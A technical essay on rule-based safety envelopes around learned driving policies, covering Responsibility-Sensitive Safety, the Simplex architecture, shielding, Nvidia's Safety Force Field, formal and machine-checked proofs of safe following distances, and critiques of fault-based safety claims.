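# Rule-based safety envelopes around learned driving policies, and what they teach about guardrails for AI agents

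## What a safety envelope is and why learned driving policies are given one

A safety envelope is a set of explicit conditions on what a machine may do, together with a component that enforces them whatever the machine's main controller proposes. Engineers build envelopes around controllers that perform well but that nobody can prove safe. The best-developed examples come from self-driving cars, above all Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical set of driving rules proposed at Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out these rules. Developers of AI agents, programs that act by using software tools, face a related problem, and the driving work gives them a detailed precedent to borrow from or reject.

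The controller inside a driving envelope is usually a learned policy, which means its behaviour comes from training and not from written rules. In most cases it is a neural network. It takes in a description of the scene, such as camera images or a list of nearby vehicles with their speeds, and outputs a command, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. Training adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until the commands score well on recorded driving or in simulation. An engineer can search a hand-written program for the line that makes the car stop behind a stationary truck, but in a network that behaviour, if it is there, comes from the weights together. The engineer cannot tell from reading them whether the car will stop for every truck or only for trucks like those in the training data.

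Formal verification, proving that a program has a stated property for every possible input, would settle such questions if it worked on networks of this size. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe scaling problems when engineers apply it directly to large models, and they regard complete verification of realistic learned systems as not yet feasible. Safety requirements are also hard to specify, because they concern objects and distances while the network's input is pixels, and a proof needs the requirement in a form that connects the two.

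Neural networks go wrong in well-known ways. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list objects that were absent from training, small malicious changes to the input that a human would not notice, and outputs that arrive late because the hardware is optimised for average rather than worst-case speed. They conclude that engineers should treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and design the rest of the system accordingly.

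### One control cycle

That design needs two further parts. The monitor is the component that checks each proposed action and allows, changes or blocks it. The fallback is the action that the car takes when the monitor refuses the proposed one, typically braking to a stop. Suppose a car with such an envelope is following a truck. Many times a second, it goes through a cycle like this one:

1. The sensors measure the gap to the truck and the speeds of both vehicles.
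2. The learned policy proposes a command, say a gentle acceleration to prepare for overtaking.
3. The monitor calculates where the car could be if it carried out that command until the next cycle. It then checks whether braking from there would still stop the car short of the truck, even if the truck braked hard.
4. If braking would suffice, the monitor passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the fallback, or cuts the acceleration to a value that passes the check.

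The monitor does not need to judge whether accelerating was a good idea. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made this point about complex controllers in general in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). There may be no way to determine whether a complex controller's command is correct, Sha wrote, but it is safe to execute if the system can recover from the resulting state. The monitor rejects commands that might lead to a state from which the system can't recover, and allows all others.

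Let S be the set of situations from which the fallback, braking, prevents a collision as long as other road users behave within the limits that the envelope assumes. The car starts in S, and the monitor passes a command only if every situation that could follow from it is also in S. If a command fails that test, the car brakes, which keeps it in S because S contains exactly the situations from which braking prevents a collision. "The car is in S" is therefore an invariant, a condition that, once true, stays true as long as the car follows the rules and the assumptions hold. The argument doesn't depend on what the learned policy proposes, so it holds even if the policy is a network that nobody understands.

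The monitor therefore has to act early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down long before the edge, when no instrument would yet register anything abnormal, because it has to avoid every state from which going over is unavoidable.

Working out S is the hard part, and the method depends on the machine. Nesti and colleagues tested their design on a motor-driven pendulum and a small wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region of states from which a simple controller is guaranteed to restore balance. Their method underestimates the true region, so it errs towards caution. Equations that cover every hazard the rover might meet are difficult to write, so they set its safety envelope directly. Such an envelope can limit speed, position and how close the machine gets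 to obstacles. The monitor returns control to the network when conditions are safe again, but this needs care, because switching rapidly between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable.

### Where the idea comes from

The arrangement is older than deep learning. In 1995, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, presented the Simplex architecture, which lets factories and weapons systems install new control software without shutting down and without trusting it. They demonstrated it with a computer balancing an inverted pendulum. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and the balancing could improve but not get worse. Sha later gave the example of the Boeing 777, which cannot brake to a stop in flight. Its sophisticated main controller should keep the aircraft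 within the region that a second, simpler controller can stabilise, and that second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with more than 25 years of service. Shielding is a later, related method. Alshiekh and colleagues, who credit Bloem and co-workers with the original proposal, adapted it to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or corrects an unsafe choice afterwards. Classical Simplex hands control to the simpler controller, whereas a shield can change a single action and leave the learner in control.

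### Why test miles are not enough

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that driving a car a very long way and counting the crashes is not enough by itself to show that the car is safe. They start from a human rate of about one fatal accident per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at an average of 30 miles per hour. Showing that a car matches human drivers would take at least that many miles. They then suppose that the public will tolerate deaths caused by machines only at a thousandth of the human rate. Testing against that target, one per billion hours, would take about 30 billion miles.

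If a car has probability *p* of a fatal accident in each hour, its chance of completing 1/*p* hours without one is (1 − *p*)^(1/*p*). The paper proves that this is at least e⁻², or about 14%, and for very small *p* it is close to e⁻¹, or 37%. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would therefore get through 30 million test miles without a death more than a third of the time, with the same record as a car that never crashes. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about three times the distance, so the paper's figures are lower bounds on the testing needed.

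Software changes make it harder to prove safety by counting test miles. Other drivers react to what the car does, so recordings made with the old software do not show how they would have reacted to the new. The paper argues that changing even one line of planning code resets the count to zero. It also argues that simulation does not solve the problem. A simulator might perfectly predict the accident rate of one version of the software, but the next version might very occasionally make an odd manoeuvre that confuses the humans nearby. Nobody has checked the simulated humans against that manoeuvre, so the simulation may miss the resulting accidents. Real miles can also mislead, since a company can collect them on empty roads.

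Some of this looks different now that driverless cars have covered so many miles. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, up from a little over 220 million three months before (Waymo, 2026). At that rate, the fleet covers the paper's first 30 million miles in under two months. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its human benchmark, or about three such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. An independent study supports the direction of that result, if not its size. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. Road miles can therefore show a car outperforming people, contrary to one reading of the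 2017 argument.

The larger figure has held up better, since driving 30 billion miles at about 50 million miles a quarter would take some 150 years. Waymo's headline category combines serious injuries with deaths, so it does not measure the fatality rate at issue. Waymo's benchmark also leaves out freeways, and Quartz (2026) adds that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads. Waymo describes the record as retrospective validation and uses a separate safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, to judge whether it is ready. This division is sensible because someone has to decide to release a car before it has any record.

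Two steps in the argument are weaker than the arithmetic. The thousandfold target is an assumption about public tolerance, based on an analogy with airbags and aviation standards. By the same calculation, demonstrating a tenfold improvement would take only 300 million miles, and Waymo's fleet has nearly driven that far. Repeating all the test miles after every change is also too strict a requirement for ordinary software, because an engineer can sometimes show that an edit to one module cannot affect the brakes. The paper's case is stronger for learned policies, because retraining can change all the weights at once, which leaves little basis for showing that the brakes are unaffected.

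The argument shows that miles driven alone cannot certify very rare failures, but it gives no evidence that an envelope can. An envelope replaces crash counts with a proof from assumptions, and someone still has to check whether those assumptions are true. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues keep statistical testing for the car's sensors because, they argue, what a camera sees depends very little on how the car drives. They estimate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough.

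### Which failures an envelope addresses

Carmakers practised safety engineering long before learned policies. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs, such as a camera losing power or a program crashing. The industry standard ISO 26262 sets target failure rates for hardware and development procedures for software. Nominal safety concerns the decisions a car makes while everything is working as designed. If a car with perfect sensors, computers and brakes pulls out into a gap that is too short, that is a failure of nominal safety, and spare hardware would not have prevented it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car could meet every functional standard and still hit everything around it because the logic in its code is bad.

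Envelopes such as RSS address nominal safety, but the monitor is itself a program on a computer, so it also needs functional safety. To provide this, Nesti and colleagues split a single chip into two isolated halves. The neural network runs under Linux in one half, while the monitor and a simple controller run in the other under an operating system that can meet strict deadlines. If the network's half crashes or is broken into, the monitor keeps working, and if the network's output arrives too late, the simple controller can take over.

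### Soundness, completeness and permissiveness

An envelope is sound if its guarantee holds on real roads, which requires the assumptions behind the proof to be true. A rule for following distance depends on an assumed limit on how hard the car in front can brake. If that car can brake harder than this limit, the proof no longer applies, and the car behind may hit it while obeying the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also call RSS sound in another sense, because its rules agree with how people interpret the legal duty to take care. A set of rules could agree with that interpretation and still use the wrong braking limit.

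The rules are complete if they cover every kind of situation in which harm can arise. An envelope with only a following-distance rule is incomplete. If a child stepped out from behind a parked van, the monitor would not intervene as long as the gap to the car in front was ample, even if every assumption about braking was true. RSS has a separate rule for areas of limited visibility because of cases like this. It can be hard to tell whether an envelope is incomplete or unsound. For example, the simplest version of the RSS following rule assumes that cars never move backwards. If a car on a hill rolls back into the one behind it, an engineer could blame either a false assumption or a missing rule.

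Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour the envelope allows. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, define it as how free a system is to operate without violating its safety constraints, and overcaution is the lack of it. Suppose a rule lets a car change lanes only when no other vehicle would have to slow down. In heavy traffic the car would never change lanes, and it would hold up everyone behind it when its own lane was blocked. Permissiveness often conflicts with soundness. To make the braking assumption true of every vehicle, a designer can assume that the car in front might stop instantly. But the monitor must then treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still, which requires gaps too large for traffic to flow normally.

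## Stating what the envelope must guarantee

No envelope can guarantee that the car never collides with anything. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow from it at any later time. Their counterexample is a car in the middle lane of a highway, with vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If a neighbour swerves into it, the car cannot escape, whatever action its monitor selects. Forbidding such positions would not help, because they arise on every highway with more than two lanes, and a car that had to avoid them could not use those highways.

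RSS offers a weaker guarantee, that the car will never cause a collision and will drive carefully enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others. For a monitor to check this, its designers had to define "cause" and "reasonable", and they drew on the law to do so.

### The duty of care, written as rules

Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, imposes a duty to take reasonable care when doing things that could hurt others. Courts decide case by case what counts as reasonable, and the answer shifts with social norms. Drivers have to make assumptions about how badly others will behave, because no one could drive while allowing for the worst that everyone nearby might do. RSS states one set of these assumptions mathematically. Its designers call it an interpretation of the duty of care and set three aims for a good interpretation.

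The rules should be sound in the legal sense, matching people's judgement of who was careful. A further check on soundness would be a proof that no collisions would happen if everyone followed the rules, a result called "utopia". The rules should also be useful, meaning permissive enough that the car does not block traffic or confuse the people around it. Finally, they should be efficiently verifiable, meaning that an engineer can prove that a particular car follows them.

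The third aim is harder than it looks because one manoeuvre can have remote consequences. *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (Shashua, 2017) gives the example of an aggressive merge that makes the car behind brake, swerve into another lane and hit someone there. If a car were responsible for every such consequence, its monitor would have to simulate the whole road far into the future before approving any action. RSS avoids this by defining duties between two road users at a time and from one moment to the next, which makes a proof by invariant possible.

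The mathematics formalises five rules that most drivers would recognise:

1. Do not hit someone from behind. This is the following-distance rule.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. The car keeps a safe sideways distance as well. On an ordinary multi-lane road, a situation counts as dangerous only when the sideways and lengthwise gaps are both too short.
3. Right of way is given, not taken. If another vehicle has run a red light and is blocking the junction, a green light does not entitle the car to drive into it.
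4. Be careful where visibility is limited. The car allows for people and vehicles hidden behind buildings or parked cars, within assumed limits on how fast they will emerge.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another. The car may cross a solid line to do this, but it may not pick a milder collision to escape a worse one.

Shashua defends the restriction in the fifth rule by arguing that severity is hard to judge from outside. A car that looks less harmful to hit may have a baby in the back seat.

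Once a situation is dangerous, each party must carry out its proper response, a set of limits on acceleration that usually amounts to braking. Whoever fails to do so is responsible for any accident that follows. If two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them must have broken the rules. Responsibility is harder to assign when an obstacle is hidden. Suppose a driver swerves at the last moment around a stopped car, and the driver behind has no room to swerve and hits the stopped car. The driver behind had kept a safe distance and could reasonably assume that the driver ahead was doing the same, so is not responsible under RSS. The driver who swerved was careless but hit nobody. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that some accidents will have no clear culprit.

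This definition depends only on whether a party followed the prescribed response. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) raises the problem that RSS could misassign responsibility when a vehicle helps someone else by departing from its proper response.

### Nvidia's Safety Force Field

The chipmaker Nvidia published a rival model, the Safety Force Field (SFF), in March 2019. In *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field*, Nistér, Lee and colleagues (2019) begin with much the same example of a boxed-in car and promise that their vehicle will not contribute to an unsafe situation. They derive everything from one principle, that road users should carry out a safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before it is too late.

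For a car, the safety procedure is to brake firmly to a stop while holding its lane or a steady course. The car's claimed set is all the road it might occupy at each moment of that stop. The set covers every rate of braking from the gentlest the procedure permits to the hardest the car can achieve. Two cars are in contention when their claimed sets include the same piece of road at the same moment.

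Suppose two cars approach each other in a single lane, each at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and the procedure demands braking of at least 5 m/s². Each needs 40 metres to stop, so their claimed sets touch when the cars are 80 metres apart. Both must brake at that point, but not before. If one car instead follows the other at the same speed, the leader might brake at its physical limit, say 8 m/s², and stop in 25 metres, while the follower still needs 40. The claimed sets touch when the gap shrinks to 15 metres, and then the follower must brake. The leader may carry on, because slowing down would close the gap faster. These distances leave out the delay before the brakes take effect.

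The safety potential, *U*, is a number that measures how far two claimed sets overlap, and it is zero when they don't. One version is based on how long the cars would have kept moving after the overlap began, which correlates with the speed of impact. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ stand for the states of the two cars (position, speed and heading), the chain rule of calculus splits the change in *U* into two terms:

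d*U*/d*t* = (∂*U*/∂*x*₁)(d*x*₁/d*t*) + (∂*U*/∂*x*₂)(d*x*₂/d*t*)

The first car can influence the first term by steering and braking, and the second car can influence the second term the same way. A car's claimed set does not grow while it carries out the safety procedure, so the procedure never makes its term positive. SFF also allows any other action that does at least as well as the procedure. If both cars comply, *U* cannot rise from zero and they never touch. If only one complies, a crash is possible, but the complying car is "not contributing" in the exact sense that its term did not add to the danger.

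### The dispute with Mobileye

A week after NVIDIA (2019) announced SFF, Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive and a co-author of RSS, responded in Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) that SFF was a "close replica" of RSS and "simply an inferior version" of it. He matched SFF's terms to those of RSS (safety procedure to proper response, reaction time to response time) and asserted that Nvidia had replicated all five RSS rules. He also objected that Nvidia never properly specified the safety procedure, and that nobody could build or assess the system without that specification.

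Nvidia declined to comment at first, according to Globes' *Shashua* (2019). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv. In *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*, Baumer (2019) reports Huang as saying that Shashua "is wrong in this matter" and that the two companies have the same goal and rely on mathematics but use different methods. Huang's reported remarks do not explain how the methods differ, but Nvidia's engineers do, and the two companies' technical documents can be compared directly.

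Mobileye's RSS and Nvidia's SFF have the same structure. Each defines an emergency manoeuvre, calculates where it would leave the car, and requires it when the safety margin runs out. Each assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle in front can brake, and each comes with a proof that there would be no collisions if everybody complied. Mobileye is right that the two are similar, but it is less clear who had the idea first. Mobileye published RSS in 2017. Nvidia's introduction to SFF came out in 2019, but it cites a mathematical paper on SFF that it also dates to 2017.

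Nvidia's case that SFF differs from RSS rests mainly on how SFF handles steering. Ng, in *DRIVE Labs*, points out that a car edging diagonally into a congested lane is not clear of its neighbours either lengthwise or sideways, yet the manoeuvre can be safe. SFF can allow it because it compares the full shapes that the cars would sweep out, which takes more computation. On marked roads, RSS checks the two distances separately and requires at least one of them to be adequate. Ng calls SFF's ability to handle such scenes, and places like parking lots, unique. That goes too far, since RSS also switches to two-dimensional paths where there are no lanes.

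The models differ more sharply on right of way. RSS builds it into the definition of a safe distance at junctions, while SFF leaves it to a separate layer of software so that a misread traffic light cannot switch off collision avoidance. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, too close for the car to stop, SFF still requires the car to brake. RSS does not hold the car responsible for hitting the pedestrian, and its formal version of the fifth rule applies only if some manoeuvre would avoid the collision altogether. Read literally, the 2017 text does not require the car to brake just to make the impact less severe, though this may well be a drafting oversight.

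RSS is stricter than SFF about swerving. Its fifth rule makes a swerve compulsory if it would prevent a crash without causing another. SFF permits the swerve, but it always permits braking along the lane instead. Nistér and colleagues distrust evasive manoeuvres outside the safety procedure because they are not guaranteed to work and may endanger a third party. The two texts therefore contradict Shashua's claim that SFF replicates the fifth rule. Response time and reaction time also correspond only loosely, because RSS includes the delay in its required distance, while SFF leaves each manufacturer to add its own margin.

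The complaint about the missing safety procedure has more merit. Nvidia's introduction to SFF offers several choices for steering and no figures for braking. RSS also leaves its figures for regulators to set, but once someone has chosen them, it specifies what each car must do. SFF, as introduced in 2019, is closer to a template for a family of envelopes.

### Blameless cars that crash

Both companies promise something about their own car's contribution to an accident, but neither promises a low number of accidents. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for almost 30 years, thinks this leaves out too much. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, he imagines a robotaxi that brakes more suddenly than people expect. Human drivers run into the back of it, always through their own fault. It is in twice as many crashes as an ordinary car, and its passengers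 are no safer because the other drivers are to blame.

Shashua had already rejected the charge that RSS exists to protect manufacturers from liability, writing that human judgement includes avoiding accidents "and not merely avoiding blame". The fifth rule is the main evidence for his claim, and it answers some of Koopman's examples. In Koopman's *The AV Blame Game* (2022), a car with the right of way meets a wrong-way driver and keeps driving in its lane until they collide. Under RSS, both cars must brake, and the one with the right of way must pull over if that would prevent the crash. Koopman also describes a real robotaxi that turned left across the path of a speeding car. The company put most of the fault on the other driver. RSS sets a stricter standard of fault than the company did and would probably not excuse the turn, because its safe distances depend on the actual speed of a visible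 car, whatever the speed limit.

It does not prohibit sudden braking, though. RSS lets a leading car brake at any time and for any reason, up to the assumed limit. The fifth rule might require that car to release its brakes if the driver behind failed to respond, but only once the gap was already too short. Good defensive drivers avoid habits that lead other people into mistakes, but the rules do not require this.

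Shashua's proposed test of RSS would not expose the problem either. He challenged critics to find an accident where RSS would assign blame differently from common sense. His team had found none among the 37 crash types into which the US road safety regulator had sorted some 6 million crashes. That is decent evidence that RSS assigns blame correctly. But in Koopman's example, the driver behind is to blame under both RSS and common sense, and the robotaxi still crashes twice as often.

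The same issue arose in a real accident on 23 January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo's defence, reported in Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026), is that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before the impact, while the company's model of a fully attentive human driver predicts a collision at about 14. Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the comparison starts too late, when the child comes into view. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars at drop-off time might have slowed down beforehand. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution".

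Waymo did not use RSS to defend the car, but RSS's fourth rule covers this kind of scene, and Mobileye illustrates it with a crowded school drop-off zone. The formal version lets the car assume an upper limit on how fast a hidden pedestrian will emerge. Whether 17 mph was slow enough would therefore depend on the limit the designers chose. If they chose a low limit, a car could hit a running child and still have followed every rule.

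Fault is still a reasonable thing to put in the guarantee, because a monitor controls only one car. It can enforce conditions on what that car does, but not a crash rate that depends partly on other road users. Fault becomes a problem when a company also uses it to measure how safe its cars have been, particularly if the company assigns the blame itself. Koopman would keep total harm per mile as the main measure and add a separate count of at-fault crashes, provided that someone independent assigns fault. If at-fault crashes fell while total harm stayed level, the robotaxis would have shifted the blame to human drivers without making the roads any safer.

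## Deriving the safe distance and proving that it holds

To enforce the rule against hitting someone from behind, a monitor must check many times a second whether the gap to the car in front is large enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define a gap as safe if the cars would never touch in a bad but plausible sequence of events. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the designers allow for. The rear car takes a moment to react, during which it might be accelerating, and then brakes to a stop at a rate it can guarantee.

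### The following distance

Six quantities go into the formula. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f, and the response time is ρ. During the response time, the rear car accelerates at no more than a_accel, and afterwards it brakes at no less than a_min,brake. The hardest braking that it allows for in the front car is a_max,brake. The safe distance is the distance that the rear car needs to stop, minus the distance that the front car covers while stopping:

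d = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a_accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake))

- v_r ρ is how far the rear car travels during the response time at its original speed.
- ½ a_accel ρ² is the extra ground that it covers by accelerating.
- (v_r + ρ a_accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) is its braking distance. A car that brakes steadily at rate *a* from speed *v* stops in *v*²/(2*a*), and this car starts braking from the higher speed that it has reached by then.
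- v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) is the front car's stopping distance. The formula subtracts it because the front car does not stop dead.

If the front car is much faster, the sum is negative and the safe distance is zero.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to RSS for logicians, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for guaranteed braking and up to 8 m/s² for the front car's braking. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the safe distance is 6 + 0.09 + 53 − 25, or about 34.1 metres. Most of that distance comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If the rear car's guaranteed braking were also 8 m/s², 7.6 metres would be enough. The proof works for any values that meet one condition, described below.

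When two cars head towards each other in the same lane, both use up the gap as they stop, so RSS adds their stopping distances. With the example values and both cars braking at 4 m/s², the safe distance at 20 m/s each is 118 metres. RSS also lets the designer require harder braking from the car driving the wrong way.

### The proper response and the proof by induction

On a single-lane road, a situation is dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance. "Dangerous" is a technical term, and the rear car still has just enough room to respond at the moment a situation becomes dangerous. It must then carry out its proper response. For the first ρ seconds, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a_accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous, and if stopped, it must stay stopped. The front car only has to avoid braking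 harder than a_max,brake.

Hasuo compares the safe distance to a precondition in program logic, a condition that guarantees a good outcome if it is true when a program starts. In RSS, the program is the proper response. The monitor therefore does not need to forecast the traffic. It checks an inequality between quantities it can measure now, and the proof covers what happens next.

The proof has to cover a whole journey, during which the car may enter and leave danger thousands of times. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this by induction, dividing the journey into stretches that each begin at a moment without danger:

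1. Before the rear car first moves, it cannot have hit anyone from behind. It may only set off when the situation is not dangerous.
2. From then on, no collision can happen until the situation becomes dangerous, because the gap has to fall below the safe distance before it can close completely.
3. When the situation does become dangerous, the rear car begins its proper response. By the definition of the safe distance, it can brake all the way to a standstill without touching the car in front.
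4. Either the danger passes while the car is braking, or the car stops and waits until it has passed. In both cases the car is back at step 2.

Each stretch ends in the same kind of situation it began in, so the argument covers a drive of any length. The argument requires the front car to follow only two rules, never reversing and never braking harder than a_max,brake.

### Checking the proof by machine

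The 2017 proof is about a page long and leaves several steps to the reader. Hasuo noted in 2022 that the existing proofs of RSS rules were mathematical but not mechanised, and warned of human error in more complex scenarios. A mechanised proof is one checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts an argument only if every step follows from the stated axioms.

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff rebuilt the argument in the proof assistant Isabelle and reported "substantial shortcomings" in the original. They say the original infers that two cars never touched during an interval because they were in the right order at its beginning and end, even though their paths could have crossed and crossed back in between. They also object that it never properly deals with the moment a car stops, when its motion changes abruptly, and that it confuses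 the response time with the interval between observations. The first objection seems harsh, because the 2017 text does consider the middle of the manoeuvre. It argues that once the cars have equal speeds, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap must be smallest either at the start or when both have stopped. However, it doesn't explain why no other permitted behaviour could be worse. The theorem still holds, and the new proof of it takes 700 lines.

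To make the induction work, Crisafulli and colleagues used an invariant based on where the cars would stop if both braked immediately, the rear car at a_min,brake and the front car at a_max,brake. The rear car's stopping point must stay behind the front car's. The gap this requires is the safe distance with the response time set to zero, which is 25 metres in the example above instead of 34.1. An invariant that the cars have not collided would be too weak, because it holds even for two cars a metre apart at motorway speed. Nor could the invariant require the full safe distance, since the gap is smaller than that during every proper response.

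Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, arrived at essentially the same invariant with a different tool, KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine a computer's step-by-step decisions with continuous motion. It is easy to see why the invariant holds:

- If the front car brakes at exactly a_max,brake, its stopping point stays where it is. If it brakes more gently, the stopping point moves forward.
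- If the rear car brakes at a_min,brake or harder, its stopping point stays put or moves back.
- The rear car's stopping point can advance only while the car is free to accelerate, and the extra 9.1 metres in the safe distance are enough to cover that.

Now suppose the cars touched. The rear car would have to be going at least as fast as the front car at that moment. Since the rear car's brakes are weaker in the calculation, it would need at least as much room to stop, and its stopping point would be at or ahead of the front car's. That contradicts the invariant, so the cars cannot touch.

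The last step works only if a_min,brake is no greater than a_max,brake. Strauss and Mitsch make the strict inequality, a_min,brake < a_max,brake, a precondition of their theorem. Hasuo calls the condition crucial and proves the result by listing how the two cars' speeds can compare as they brake. The rear car may be faster throughout, slower throughout, or slower at first and faster later. It can never be faster at first and slower later, because that would require braking harder than the front car.

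The machine-checked versions make the other assumptions explicit. Crisafulli and colleagues assume perfect sensors, correct identification of every road user, drivers who all follow the same strategy, and cars that stay in their lanes. They also assume that a car accelerates exactly as its controller commands, which would not hold on a slope or a slippery road.

Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the safe distance is as short as it can be. If the cars start even slightly closer, some permitted behaviour leads to a collision. A designer who wants a shorter distance must therefore assume more, as Crisafulli and colleagues did. A car can measure its own acceleration, so the monitor can use the actual acceleration during the response time instead of the maximum. They proved that this is safe too. With their example values, a car following another at a steady 110 km/h needs 69 metres instead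 of 90 if the response time is one second. If the response time is 30 milliseconds, the distance falls by only a metre, from 40 to 39, so the refinement helps human drivers more than computers.

A proof about a model does not automatically apply to the code in a car. Strauss and Mitsch proved that particular controllers stay within the envelope and translated them into Python in a way that preserves safety, apart from rounding errors. They also derived a monitor from the model and tested it in simulation on a faulty controller that accelerated for one step too long. The monitor raised the alarm at that step, when the proper response could still have prevented the crash.

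### A crash midway through braking

While modelling the formula, Koopman and colleagues noticed that it compares the cars' positions only after both have stopped. If a_min,brake is the larger number, meaning the rear car has better brakes, the rear car can hit the front car while braking, even though the formula puts its stopping point behind the front car's.

Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the front car at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 4 m/s². The rear car holds its speed for the response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 15 + 56.25 − 50 = 21.25 metres. The table tracks the cars from that initial gap as if they could pass through each other.

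| Time since the front car braked | Rear car's speed | Front car's speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 21.25 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 18 m/s | 15.75 m |
| 2.44 s | 14.5 m/s | 10.2 m/s | 0 m |
| 3.5 s | 6 m/s | 6 m/s | −2.25 m |
| 4.25 s | 0 m/s | 3 m/s | −1.13 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m |

The rear car hits the front car after about 2.4 seconds, at a closing speed of 4.2 m/s (15 km/h), although by calculation the cars end up just touching at rest.

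The gap shrinks until the cars' speeds are equal and then grows, so the correct distance is the total amount by which it shrinks. The cars get 5.5 metres closer during the response time. By then the rear car is 12 m/s faster but brakes 4 m/s² harder, so the speeds take another three seconds to become equal, and the gap shrinks by a further 12²/(2 × 4) = 18 metres. The rear car therefore needs 23.5 metres, 2.25 more than the formula gives. Koopman and colleagues calculate both distances and require the larger one whenever the rear car brakes harder and is faster at the end of the response time.

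The error can also occur when both cars start at the same speed. If both are travelling at 20 m/s and the other values stay the same, the original formula gives a negative number. The safe distance is then taken as zero, which allows the rear car to drive bumper to bumper when it actually needs a gap of one metre.

None of this refutes the original theorem, because the proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. The mistake is applying the formula where that condition fails. It is easy to make because the condition appears in the middle of the proof, not in the definition of the safe distance or the statement of the formula. The same paper suggests a larger a_min,brake for robotic cars because they brake more effectively than people. An engineer who follows that advice and also lowers a_max,brake for a heavy truck ahead could violate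 the condition without noticing.

The condition applies to the values used in the formula, not to the cars' actual brakes. A car with excellent brakes can safely follow a truck with poor ones if its monitor assumes that the truck brakes harder than the car's own guaranteed rate. If the truck then brakes more gently, the gap can only be larger than predicted. The corrected formula is still useful, because in the example above this assumption would make the car keep about 46 metres away when 23.5 would be enough.

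A year before Mobileye published RSS, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) solved the same problem for cars that react instantly, with a proof machine-checked in Isabelle. If the rear car would stop short of the front car's present position, there is no collision. If it would stop level with the front car's final position or beyond, a collision is certain. If it would stop between those positions, a collision is possible only if the rear car is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the front car. In that case, the gap must exceed the square of the difference in speed divided by twice the difference in braking. The speeds at the end of the response time in the example, 30 and 18 m/s, give the same 18 metres.

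Koopman and colleagues omit the condition that the rear car stops sooner, which makes their correction too cautious in some cases. Suppose two cars react instantly. The rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², and the front car is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The original formula gives 77.5 metres, which is enough. The corrected formula, applied literally, gives 200 metres, because it uses the time at which the speeds would become equal, 20 seconds, which is long after both cars have stopped. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) later published the full proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of machine-checked mathematics, and its 2026 version includes a part on reaction time.

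### From two cars to a full road

RSS checks each neighbouring car separately. For each one, the monitor calculates the greatest acceleration that the proper response permits, and the car obeys the lowest of these limits. If one limit is 2 m/s² and another is −4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² and satisfies both. The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

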